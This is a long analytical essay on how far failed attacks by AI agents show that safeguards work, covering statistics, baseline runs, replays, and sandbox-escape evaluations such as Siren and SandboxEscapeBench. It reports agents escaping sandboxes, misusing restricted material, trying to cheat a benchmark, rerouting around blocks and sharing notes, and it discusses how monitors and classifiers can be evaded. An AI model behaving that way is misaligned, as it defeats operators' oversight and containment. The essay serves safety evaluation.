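Agents can fail at the same task in different ways, as nine logs from a university hacking contest illustrate. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran several AI agents on the 17 challenges that the human teams had faced. They then picked an easy, a medium and a hard challenge that three of the agent systems had all failed, and asked one of the challenge writers to read the logs.

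In one challenge, the agents had to recover a password from a program. All three recognised what sort of problem it was. Two found the scrambled form of the password but could not unscramble it, which Tang and colleagues blame on limits in the environment. The third never found the scrambled password and did not understand how to work with the program.

Another challenge was a programming puzzle written as a story. One agent misread the story, wrote a solution that failed, and then kept rewriting the same solution in different words until it ran out of time.

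The third challenge was to recover data from unfamiliar hardware. Two agents didn't know enough and failed almost immediately. The other switched to better tools and recovered part of what it needed before problems with the environment stopped it.

A results table would show nine identical failures. It would not distinguish the agent that was making progress on the hardware challenge from the two that weren't.

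Tang and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the environment mattered. They say it ended several of these runs, and that agents could not use some tools because security restrictions denied them administrator rights. Yet they conclude that such problems did not affect performance, partly because the agents scored well in the contest overall. A good overall score is weak evidence about these nine logs, which they chose because the agents failed, so their more specific statements seem safer to believe.

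The best evidence about environments comes from a fourth agent system, which did better than the others but left five challenges unsolved. In one of them, it had to analyse a program with a graphical window. The program could not start because the sandbox had no display, and the agent spent the rest of its budget trying to run it.

Its developers later returned to the five challenges with a person watching and helping the agent. On this one, the person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and read its code instead, gave it a word list that a firewall had prevented it from downloading, and suggested that it look at more of the code. The agent then solved the challenge. With this kind of help, it solved two of the five.

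The agent used up its budget because of the missing display, which nobody had intended as a safeguard. The firewall also blocked the agent, and a log of denied connections would have recorded that. If the flag had been a company secret, a reader who searched the log for a block could easily have credited the firewall with stopping the attack.

### Unsolved tasks and unsolvable ones

The remaining cause is that the task was impossible. This is the hardest cause to recognise, because the agent may be willing, skilled and well equipped, and the transcript will show a long series of competent attempts that all fail, as it would if a really good safeguard had stopped them.

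The simplest way to rule out this cause is to know that the task has a solution. Wang and colleagues had an input that triggered each flaw in CyberGym, and they ran that input again to make sure. The task o4-mini failed was therefore possible. Designers of hacking contests do much the same when they plant a flag and a route to it. Deng and colleagues point out, however, that real systems may have no exploitable weakness.

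When no solution is known, people tend to rely on the record of past attempts, which is a poor substitute. In the university contest, the best autonomous agent failed five challenges, and no other autonomous agent solved any of them. About 2% of the human teams solved one of those five and about 2% solved another, so at least two were possible. No human team solved the other three.

One agent's failures are also a poor guide to what another can do, even when both run on the same model. Wang and colleagues tested four agent programs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and all four had similar success rates. Together, however, they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best program alone. The programs mostly solved different tasks, and the model could solve many of the tasks it failed in one program when it ran in another.

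ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on when they broke into Hugging Face, has the same problem on a larger scale. No model at OpenAI had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, have no solution of the intended kind.

So there are more supposedly unsolvable tasks than unsolved ones. If the estimate is right, agents must have solved at least 70 to 160 tasks that they could not have solved as intended. The number is higher if some of the 198 unsolved tasks are solvable but have been too hard so far. Agents may have used a different flaw from the intended one, or found a shortcut that satisfied the scoring. The estimate could also be too high.

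The 198 tasks may not all be impossible, and the other 700 may not all have worked as designed. When an agent fails one of the 198, it may lack the skill or the task may have no solution, and the transcript may not show which.

A safeguard is meant to make the attacker's task impossible, so the question for a safeguard is whether the task would have been possible without it. The agents that looked in July for a way from Hugging Face's network to the ExploitGym targets would probably have failed even if Hugging Face had switched off all its barriers.

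## How much a run of failures should change belief

A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a safeguard works if the agent would probably have succeeded without it. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that an attempt fails if the safeguard works, divided by the probability that it fails if the safeguard doesn't work.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a working safeguard stops every attack and that attacks against a useless one fail as often as they would with no safeguard.

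Suppose a clumsy agent fails 90% of the time without the safeguard. One failure against the safeguard then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If a better agent fails only 20% of the time without the safeguard, one failure has a ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. Someone who initially gave the safeguard a 50% chance of working should raise that to about 53% after the clumsy agent's failure, or to about 83% after the better agent's. The two transcripts might look much the same. Testers can measure the 90% and the 20% by running the agents without the safeguard, but a reader who has only the log has to guess them.

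When attempts are independent, their ratios multiply. Fifteen failures by the clumsy agent have a combined ratio of about 4.9, nearly as high as the ratio for a single failure by the better one. Failures that share a cause are much weaker evidence. Suppose nine targets in ten have no way in, with or without the safeguard, and an agent always gets into the tenth if the safeguard is useless. If the agent attacks one target a thousand times and the safeguard is useless, there is still a 90% chance that every attempt will fail. The ratio for the whole run is 1.1, the same as for one attempt.

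### When finding nothing counts

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) used likelihoods to test the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. In his main example, a fossil that is intermediate between two living species is evidence that they had a common ancestor. Sober argues that failing to find one is evidence against a common ancestor, because the failure is at least slightly more probable if there was no such ancestor. But fossils are rare, and most searches would find nothing either way, so the failure may be very weak evidence.

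If a breach would be evidence that a safeguard has a hole, the lack of a breach is some evidence that it doesn't. Taken literally, Anderson's verdict that a failed attack leaves a system's security "unknown" is therefore slightly too strong, though the evidence may be too weak to matter.

A run of failures should not change belief if the attempts could not have succeeded anyway. In the transcripts where AISI's model B4 did almost nothing but apologise, for example, the attempts would have failed against any safeguard or none. Their likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and collecting more of them wouldn't help show whether the safeguard works.

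Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* objects to a stricter rule, under which absence counts as evidence only when people would have strongly expected to find something. Geologists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, but they still argue from absence. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions behind their hypothesis. With a failed attack, one such assumption might be that the agent looked in the right folder. This is a good reason to investigate a failure, but it doesn't justify more confidence in the safeguard until somebody has done so.

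### Tests that a bad safeguard would fail

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a stricter standard, which she calls severity. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that a result supports a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false. If the safeguard in the example is useless, an attempt by the clumsy agent has a 10% chance of revealing this, and an attempt by the better agent has an 80% chance. Mayo adds that a sincere effort to find flaws doesn't make a test severe. A determined agent can attack a barrier and still have almost no chance of finding the hole.

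So far, severity and the likelihood ratio lead to much the same conclusions. But Mayo objects that a likelihood ratio compares a claim with only one rival at a time, and that rival may fit the data badly. In an example she discusses, someone sees a single white swan. This refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black" is infinite. Yet one sighting is hardly a test of whether the figure is 90%, 60% or 30%.

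The ratio of 5 has this weakness because it compares a perfect safeguard with a useless one. Many real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. The table shows how well failures by the better agent distinguish a perfect safeguard from three imperfect ones, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Share of otherwise successful attacks that the imperfect safeguard stops | Chance that one attempt fails | Ratio after one failure | Ratio after ten failures |
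|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5 | about 9.8 million |
| Half | 60% | 1.7 | about 165 |
| Nine in ten | 92% | 1.1 | about 2.3 |

Ten failed attacks nearly rule out the possibility that a safeguard is useless, but they are weak evidence against the possibility that it lets through one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An operator may well care most about the second possibility.

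Mayo is arguing with van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who favour Bayesian tests. Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief and update a prior belief as evidence arrives. Mayo accepts that the problem of missing rivals affects tests that compare only two hypotheses, not Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian can include leaky safeguards among the hypotheses, as the table does. The two sides still disagree about whether it matters that testers would have stopped whenever the results looked good. Mayo thinks it does, because that policy can make a misleading result more likely.

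### Three hundred attempts or five

Even without a baseline, researchers can estimate how often attacks get past the safeguard. Doctors have a rule of thumb for this, the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability in each trial is about 3/*n*.

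If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, then *n* independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 attempts with no breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%. If the real rate were higher, 300 attempts in a row would fail less than one time in twenty. A rate of 1% would still mean about 100 breaches in 10,000 attempts, which matters to a company that launches tens of thousands of agents in a day.

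*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. An old contrast dye, which radiologists use to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none has the reaction. Under the rule, the upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. So 167 patients are too few to show that the new dye is even as safe as the old one.

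Now suppose that the 300 attempts repeat just five strategies. If the system stays the same and each strategy either works on it or doesn't, repeating a strategy adds no evidence. The log then contains five trials, if the strategies are independent of each other. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), a paper cautioning surgeons about operations with no recorded complications, gives the rule of three only for more than 30 cases. So five trials require the exact formula, which gives a bound of about 45%.

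The same log therefore supports a bound of 1% or 45%, depending on how different the attempts were. The right figure may lie in between, since two attempts at one strategy often differ in their details. Karger and Schell's 69,000 tests of the Multics hardware show a similar gap. If the tests were independent, the bound would be roughly one in 23,000. But the program had only 22 kinds of test, and 22 independent trials would give a bound of about 13%.

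Even the 45% figure depends on generous assumptions. The attempts aren't independent if the agents run on the same model and share its blind spots, or if they read one another's notes. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't change, so that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next. A newer model, or the same model with better tools, has its own *p*, and the old failures put no bound on it. The five strategies also aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try, because they are just the ones the agents in the test happened to think of.

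Winkler and colleagues object instead that the rule ignores what people already know. Before the trial of the new dye, a doctor might reasonably expect about the same risk as with the old one and be 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, far lower than the rule's 1.8%. The limit depends heavily on the choice of prior. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

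This criticism is fair when good prior knowledge exists, as it does for the doctor, who has years of experience with a similar dye and whose patients don't try to defeat it. An operator's experience with last year's agents is a less reliable basis for a prior about next year's agents.

Winkler and colleagues also show that using a cautious upper bound for an error rate can lead people to underestimate a danger. A trial programme that screened newborns for rare disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when it gave its first positive, for Smith's daughter. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the researchers' own lower estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. Similarly, an operator who assumes the worst about the false-alarm rate of a monitor that has never raised a false alarm could dismiss its first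 alarm too easily.

### A billion hours of testing

Observing more failed attacks strengthens the evidence that a safeguard works, but nobody can observe enough of them to support the most demanding claims. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined what an engineer could conclude from a failure-free test when the requirement is as strict as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

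If an engineer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the engineer would need to have watched a billion already, which would take more than 110,000 years on a single machine.

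A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test starts. Long tests are necessary because some faults stay hidden for very long periods. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

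A repair makes the past record less informative because it can introduce a new fault. The only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. For example, once OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, failed attacks on the old version were a poor guide to the new one.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and testers can now run many agents at once. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is sound and whether the software that judges the results can recognise a failure. If ten thousand sandboxes have the same set-up mistake, it will affect all ten thousand failed attacks run in them. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had proposed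 a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had meant that anyone can work out how much testing a claim needs and then decide whether it is affordable.

### Measuring effort instead of time

Calculations based on hours of testing assume that the test resembles normal use. This is hard to achieve for an aircraft and harder for a system under attack, because attackers look for situations the designers did not expect. A system can also run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it.

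*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security by attackers' effort instead of by time. Effort would include money, time, skill and experience, as well as anything an attacker learns by practising on another system. Engineers could then estimate the "effort to breach" in the way they estimate the time until a machine breaks down. A statement such as "the system has a 90% chance of surviving an attack of this size" would describe the system's strength, regardless of how often people attacked it.

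Littlewood and colleagues called the idea tentative, and much of their paper explains why it is difficult. One problem is that failed attempts can bring an attacker closer to success. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible passwords and an attacker tries them at random without repeating any. The first guess has a one in 1,000 chance of success. After 990 failures, only ten passwords remain, and the next guess has a one in ten chance. The rule of three would put the upper bound on that chance at about 0.3%, because it doesn't account for what the attacker learns from failures. The attacker could also sell or give the list of wrong passwords to someone else, much as OpenAI's agents left notes for one another.

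On the other hand, attackers usually try their most promising ideas first, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel out, which would make a constant chance of success a reasonable approximation. They had no data to test this.

Another problem is how to add up effort. The simplest model counts only the total, so 300 ten-minute attempts are equivalent to one fifty-hour attempt. Littlewood and colleagues questioned this assumption, and it often won't hold for agents. An agent that starts from scratch every ten minutes may never finish a long attack, no matter how many times it tries. The attacks on the company network in Deng and colleagues' study are examples of such long attacks. If each agent can read its predecessors' notes, the short attempts become much more like one long attempt.

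Effort is hard to measure in people, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran two experiments to investigate the difficulties (*Towards operational measures of computer security*, 1995). Effort is easier to measure in an AI agent because its operator can record the tokens, tool calls and money it uses. These figures still need interpretation, as B4's long runs of apologies showed.

### Predictions with no deadline

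If failed attacks can never show that a system is secure, a critic can go on forever calling it insecure. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks this is a serious problem. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), he points out that the prediction "somebody will guess this password" has no deadline, so it can't be refuted by any length of time in which nobody does. He had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and even that did not refute the prediction.

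The same is true of the claim that a safeguard is necessary. To refute it, someone would need a system that is secure without the safeguard, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. The claim that a safeguard is sufficient is much easier to refute, because a single break-in is enough. Herley worries that organisations keep finding reasons to add safeguards but never get evidence that would let them drop one. If an engineer suggests removing a monitor because 300 attacks have failed without it, a colleague can always reply that the 301st might succeed.

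Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. The colleague might say that without the monitor, at least one attempt in ten by a particular agent will succeed within fifty hours. Failed attacks can count against this claim, because if it were true, thirty independent attempts of that length would all fail at most about 4% of the time. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be tested this way, because its defender can always say that the attackers in the test weren't motivated enough.

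Herley also explains why a safeguard may be useful even if removing it seems to change nothing. Lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also take an easier route and leave the safeguard untested. In July, agents could get online through OpenAI's package service, so removing the controls on direct connections might have changed the number of escapes very little, even if those controls were useful.

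His argument is about conclusive refutation, though, and belief can change without it. Someone who thinks an insecure system would probably be breached within a year should worry less after two years of serious attacks without a breach. The likelihood ratio reflects this, but only for people willing to say roughly when they would expect the breach. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. This is a good account of what to do after a breach, but it helps less with a long run of failed attacks, which supplies no counterexamples.

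### Proof from the design

Karger and Schell wanted assurance to come from a system's design. A proof, where one is available, avoids much of the need to count failed attacks, because it can cover every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection, has such a proof, but the proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. Herley notes that if this assumption were wrong, a successful attack would expose the error.

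Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs about software. A proof may contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better tools to reduce errors but not to remove the risk of a mismatch. For example, a correct proof that OpenAI's outbound controls blocked every direct connection would not have covered the package service.

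In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which this was yet possible. In 2011 they complained that, although the tools had improved a good deal, nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

Their later paper also suggests a way to combine proofs with tests. A proof is mainly evidence about whether a system has no faults at all, and they call the probability that it has none its "probability of perfection". Suppose an imperfect proof persuades someone that a safeguard has an even chance of being flawless. Suppose also that a flawed version would let through 1% of attempts. After 300 independent attempts fail, the probability that the safeguard is flawless rises from 50% to about 95%. If the 300 attempts repeat only five strategies, and each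 strategy has a 1% chance of defeating a flawed version, the probability rises to about 51%.

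## Runs with and without the safeguard

The most direct way to find out how often an agent would have failed anyway is to do baseline runs, where the same agent tries the same task with the safeguard removed or weakened.

In the billing example, the company could copy the set-up to a spare machine, remove the access rule from the administrator's folder and give the agent the same job again. If the agent reads the settings file in nine runs out of ten, the access rule very probably explains the original failure. If the agent still gets "permission denied", something else in the sandbox was blocking it.

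A baseline run, in which the agent attempts the same attack without the safeguard, tests several other explanations for a failed attack at once. An agent that refuses, gives up early, lacks skill, has broken tools or faces an impossible task will fail with or without the safeguard. The comparison therefore reveals a problem even when nobody can tell from the transcript which of these caused the failure. The model, instructions, tools and budget all have to be the same in both runs. Testers also have to let the agent run without the safeguard, which can be dangerous.

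### Fewer attempts, blocked attempts, noticed attempts

A safeguard can discourage agents from attacking, block their attacks or alert someone to them. In the invented figures below, three safeguards each leave 24 unnoticed breaches in 1,000 runs, but in different ways.

| | Attempts | Failed attempts | Breaches | Unnoticed breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 300 | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Written rule against leaving the sandbox | 30 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
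| Access control | 300 | 276 | 24 | 24 |
| Monitor that raises an alarm | 300 | 60 | 240 | 24 |

The written rule works only on agents that are inclined to obey it. Of the agents that attack anyway, 80% get through, the same share as with no safeguard. The monitor prevents an attack only if somebody acts on its alarm. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders traced an alert to its cause and the on-call staff let the run continue. The access control doesn't depend on obedience or a quick response, though a better attacker may find a way around it.

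Judging these safeguards by the number of failed attempts would give strange results. Runs with the access control had 276 failed attempts and runs with the written rule had only six, so the rule would seem to do almost nothing. Runs with the monitor had the same number as runs with no safeguard.

Real safeguards often combine these effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Testers would have to run these parts separately to find out which matters most.

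### Siren and the sandboxes with holes

Anthropic published an unusually large comparison of this kind in November 2026. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the evaluation, which gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file, would help the model finish the task.

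*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 weak sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Anthropic put each weak sandbox inside a second, hardened one to keep the models away from real systems. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. For the baseline, Anthropic first ran six Claude models through the scenarios without the safeguards that its products normally have.

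According to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic separately recorded whether a model reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used what was there, and whether it did so without any reasonable authorisation. The last is "misaligned use", or misuse for short.

A model's results depend heavily on whether one counts every scenario in which it reached outside or only those in which it misused what it found. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, that is roughly 360 to 540 cases of reaching outside and 10 to 27 of misuse. Two older models misused what they found much more often, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%.

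Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules to the models' instructions. One rule is to stop and report when the task requires something the model hasn't been given. Each model became between 68% and 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox, and the rate for newer models fell to about 2% or less.

The drop in escape attempts is good evidence that the rules work on these models in these scenarios, because the same models had faced the same scenarios without the rules. It is no evidence about the sandboxes' security, because each sandbox had a hole that remained after Anthropic added the rules. An operator who saw only the later logs would find almost no escape attempts and might well conclude that the sandbox was sound.

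Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren could hardly show this, because all its barriers were deliberately flawed. 杨 reports Anthropic's more cautious position that these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, so they had an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. The tool cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. As with the rules, the rate fell because the models chose to act differently.

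The baseline depended on a few sentences in the scenarios. Some scenarios gave the model wide powers over its machine, or asked for a thorough search and an account of where it had looked. Removing this text cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

A comparison of runs with and without a safeguard can mislead badly if the agents' instructions change at the same time. Suppose a company installs a new access control and, in the same week, deletes a line telling its agents to search everywhere. Attempts to leave the sandbox could fall sharply because of the deletion, and the company would wrongly credit the access control.

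The comparison between older and newer models has a similar weakness, because the models differ in many ways. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), O'Rahilly says Anthropic added material on respecting boundaries to its training, which "could be a driving factor" in the improvement. That is a reasonable guess, but other differences between the models could also have contributed to the fall from 25.8% to about 1%. The test of the six rules avoids this problem because it added them to an otherwise unchanged scenario.

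The percentages come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting, and Anthropic says they are not estimates of how often models escape in ordinary use. The results are also uncertain because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

### Breaking out of a container on purpose

Siren measures what a model does when a hole is available and nobody has asked it to escape. SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK AI Security Institute and a researcher at Oxford released in March 2026, measures whether an agent can escape a sandbox if it tries, which also helps in interpreting a failed attack.

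In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put each agent in a container, a common and fairly light kind of sandbox. The container runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with stronger isolation. The agent's goal is to read a flag stored on the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that succeeds has broken out of the container but is still cut off from real systems.

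Marchand and colleagues put a weakness in each of the 18 tasks and have a working solution for each one. This rules out the impossible tasks that made the ExploitGym results so hard to interpret. They tell the agent that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness to use. Experts graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Tasks at the easiest two levels should take less than half an hour, and those at the hardest level an hour or two.

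In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve careless configuration. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

Those zeros were not a reliable safety margin, though an operator could easily have read them as one. Within about two months, Marchand and colleagues had to add an update because Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. The agents in the update had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget, which may explain part of the improvement. The cause hardly matters to the operator, since a real attacker might have both the newer model and the larger budget.

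Marchand and colleagues had already warned against this reading. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling brought a similar improvement. That trend was an average over many tasks, though, and a single weakness might be exploitable only above a certain budget. They concluded that a lack of successes at one budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

Some attempts failed more because the model gave up than because it lacked ability. In 92% of its failed attempts, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, which Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training made it a worse agent. Giving up so often probably explains at least part of the gap, in which case 27% underestimates what GPT-5.2 could do.

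Claude Mythos Preview's 14 failures are odder still, because in every one the agent had crashed its own sandbox while attacking it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's run. That is sensible, and OpenAI's responders did investigate when agents brought down the package service in July. But when the Multics team crashed the machine they were attacking in 1972, the maintenance staff blamed a disk. An operator who restarts a crashed sandbox without investigating the cause is relying on luck as well as isolation.

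### From known weaknesses to unknown ones

SandboxEscapeBench covers only known weaknesses. According to AISI's summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed weakness. An operator who keeps a sandbox up to date has presumably fixed those, and mainly wants to know about weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

An agent's failure to escape from such a sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure if the agent also fails most of the benchmark's tasks, which are known to have holes. If the agent solves nearly all of those tasks but still fails to escape, the sandbox probably doesn't have the kind of ordinary mistake that the agent finds easily.

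The evidence about undiscovered flaws is still thin, even with the stronger agent. Information about the benchmark's weaknesses is public, and a model may have learned it in training, although AISI also keeps a private set of tasks. Finding a new flaw is different from exploiting a known one. Marchand and colleagues tested part of this difference by telling two models which weakness was present. GPT-5 hardly improved, but Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled, so it had often been failing to find a weakness that it could exploit.

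An agent's high score on known weaknesses probably overstates its chance of finding an unknown one. Anyone who used that score as the baseline would expect too many successful attacks and treat a failed one as stronger evidence for the safeguard than it is.

A low score isn't a reliable upper limit on an agent's ability to escape, though. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four unintended ways out, which the team had to close. Most came from mistakes that security specialists had made in the set-up. An agent might fail to use the planted weakness and still escape through one that the testers don't know about. In June and July, OpenAI's agents found two previously unknown flaws in the package service, so at least some agents can do this on real infrastructure.

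The benchmark doesn't test one of its safeguards, the outer virtual machine. This machine had no known weaknesses, and the agents had no reason to attack it because reading the flag completed the task. Even if no agent ever breached it, that would be very weak evidence that it works.

### The production setup after July

The July break-in was something like a baseline run. OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the standard system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

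OpenAI later ran preliminary tests with the production setup in place, and attacks on infrastructure fell below 1% of the baseline. Such a large drop makes it quite plausible that the July attack would have been far smaller with the usual safeguards on.

The figure doesn't show which safeguard caused the reduction. A system prompt might persuade an agent not to attack, while a classifier might stop an attack as it begins. If most of the reduction came from the prompt, much of it could disappear with an agent that disregards its instructions. The figure also measures how often agents attack, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's network or package service would withstand the remaining attacks.

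The precision of such a percentage depends on the number of attacks in the baseline. Suppose the baseline runs produced 20 attacks, and an equal number of runs with the safeguards produced none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as around 15% of the baseline. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 baseline attacks and none with the safeguards on.

Even a rate of 1% might not be low enough when thousands of agents run at once and share notes. If one agent finds a way out and posts it on a message board, it matters much less how many agents would have found it on their own.

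OpenAI turns the classifiers off to measure a model's ability, so the production setup may work in products but be unavailable in the tests where the July attack began. Those tests need some other protection, such as a better sandbox or a monitor that doesn't interfere with the task.

### Replaying a recorded attack

OpenAI also tested a reviewing model, which checks an agent's actions for danger, by replaying past runs. In a replay, testers apply a safeguard to an existing transcript and record what it would have flagged or blocked. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

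Anthropic's engineers ran a similar test of auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, by replaying cases of misuse from Siren. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* that in 96% to 100% of these cases, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material.

Replays have advantages over new runs. An agent rarely does the same thing twice, so a difference between two sets of live runs may be due to chance. If two checkers read the same transcript, any difference between their verdicts comes from the checkers. A replay also can't harm anyone, and it lets testers use attacks that would be hard to stage again, such as the July incident, which involved thousands of agents and two months of accumulated notes.

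The weakness of testing a safeguard on recorded runs is that the agent cannot react to it. Until the safeguard first blocks an action, the transcript is a fair record of what would have happened, provided the agent didn't know about the safeguard. After that, the transcript only shows what the agent did when nothing was blocked. A live agent might have stopped, asked for permission or tried another way in.

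Agents in the July incident often tried another route after being blocked. When OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent on 9 July, it went through the package service instead. When Hugging Face's allowlist stopped one approach, the agent found two others. A replay that ended with "connection blocked" would have made both blocks look like successes for the safeguard.

Suppose a checker misses 4% of forbidden commands, the worst case in Anthropic's range, and a blocked agent rewrites its command and tries again, up to ten tries in all. If each try has an independent 4% chance of getting past the checker, the agent succeeds about 34% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if the checker recognises the agent's aim however the command is worded. It could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal.

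The number of cases matters too. If a newer Claude model misused something in 0.6% of 1,700 scenarios, there would be only about ten cases to replay. Even if auto mode blocked all ten, and they were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 26%. The roughly 440 cases of misuse by Mythos 5 would give a much tighter estimate, but Mythos 5 is an older model and may behave differently from the newer one.

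Replaying only misuse also can't show how often a checker blocks harmless work, since a checker that blocked every command would score 100%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say that Anthropic used Siren both to test auto mode and to tune it. If the same scenarios served both purposes, auto mode's score will be somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. Cross concludes that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action, but the replays measured only the checker, so that conclusion relies on separate research about users who become careless with approvals.

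When Anthropic combined the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode in live runs, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misuse disappeared in five of the six models and fell to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Because agents can react in live runs, these results are stronger evidence than the replay that the whole combination works. But they show less about auto mode's own effect, since the rules alone had already removed most of the attempts, leaving few for auto mode to block.

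For a monitor that only raises alarms, how early it flags dangerous actions matters more than how many it flags. If OpenAI's reviewing model flagged an agent's first dangerous action and somebody stopped the run, the later actions it missed would never have happened, and "most" would understate how well the monitor worked. If it missed the first few actions and flagged the rest, the agent might already have succeeded. The replay also doesn't test whether the people who receive an alarm would act on it.

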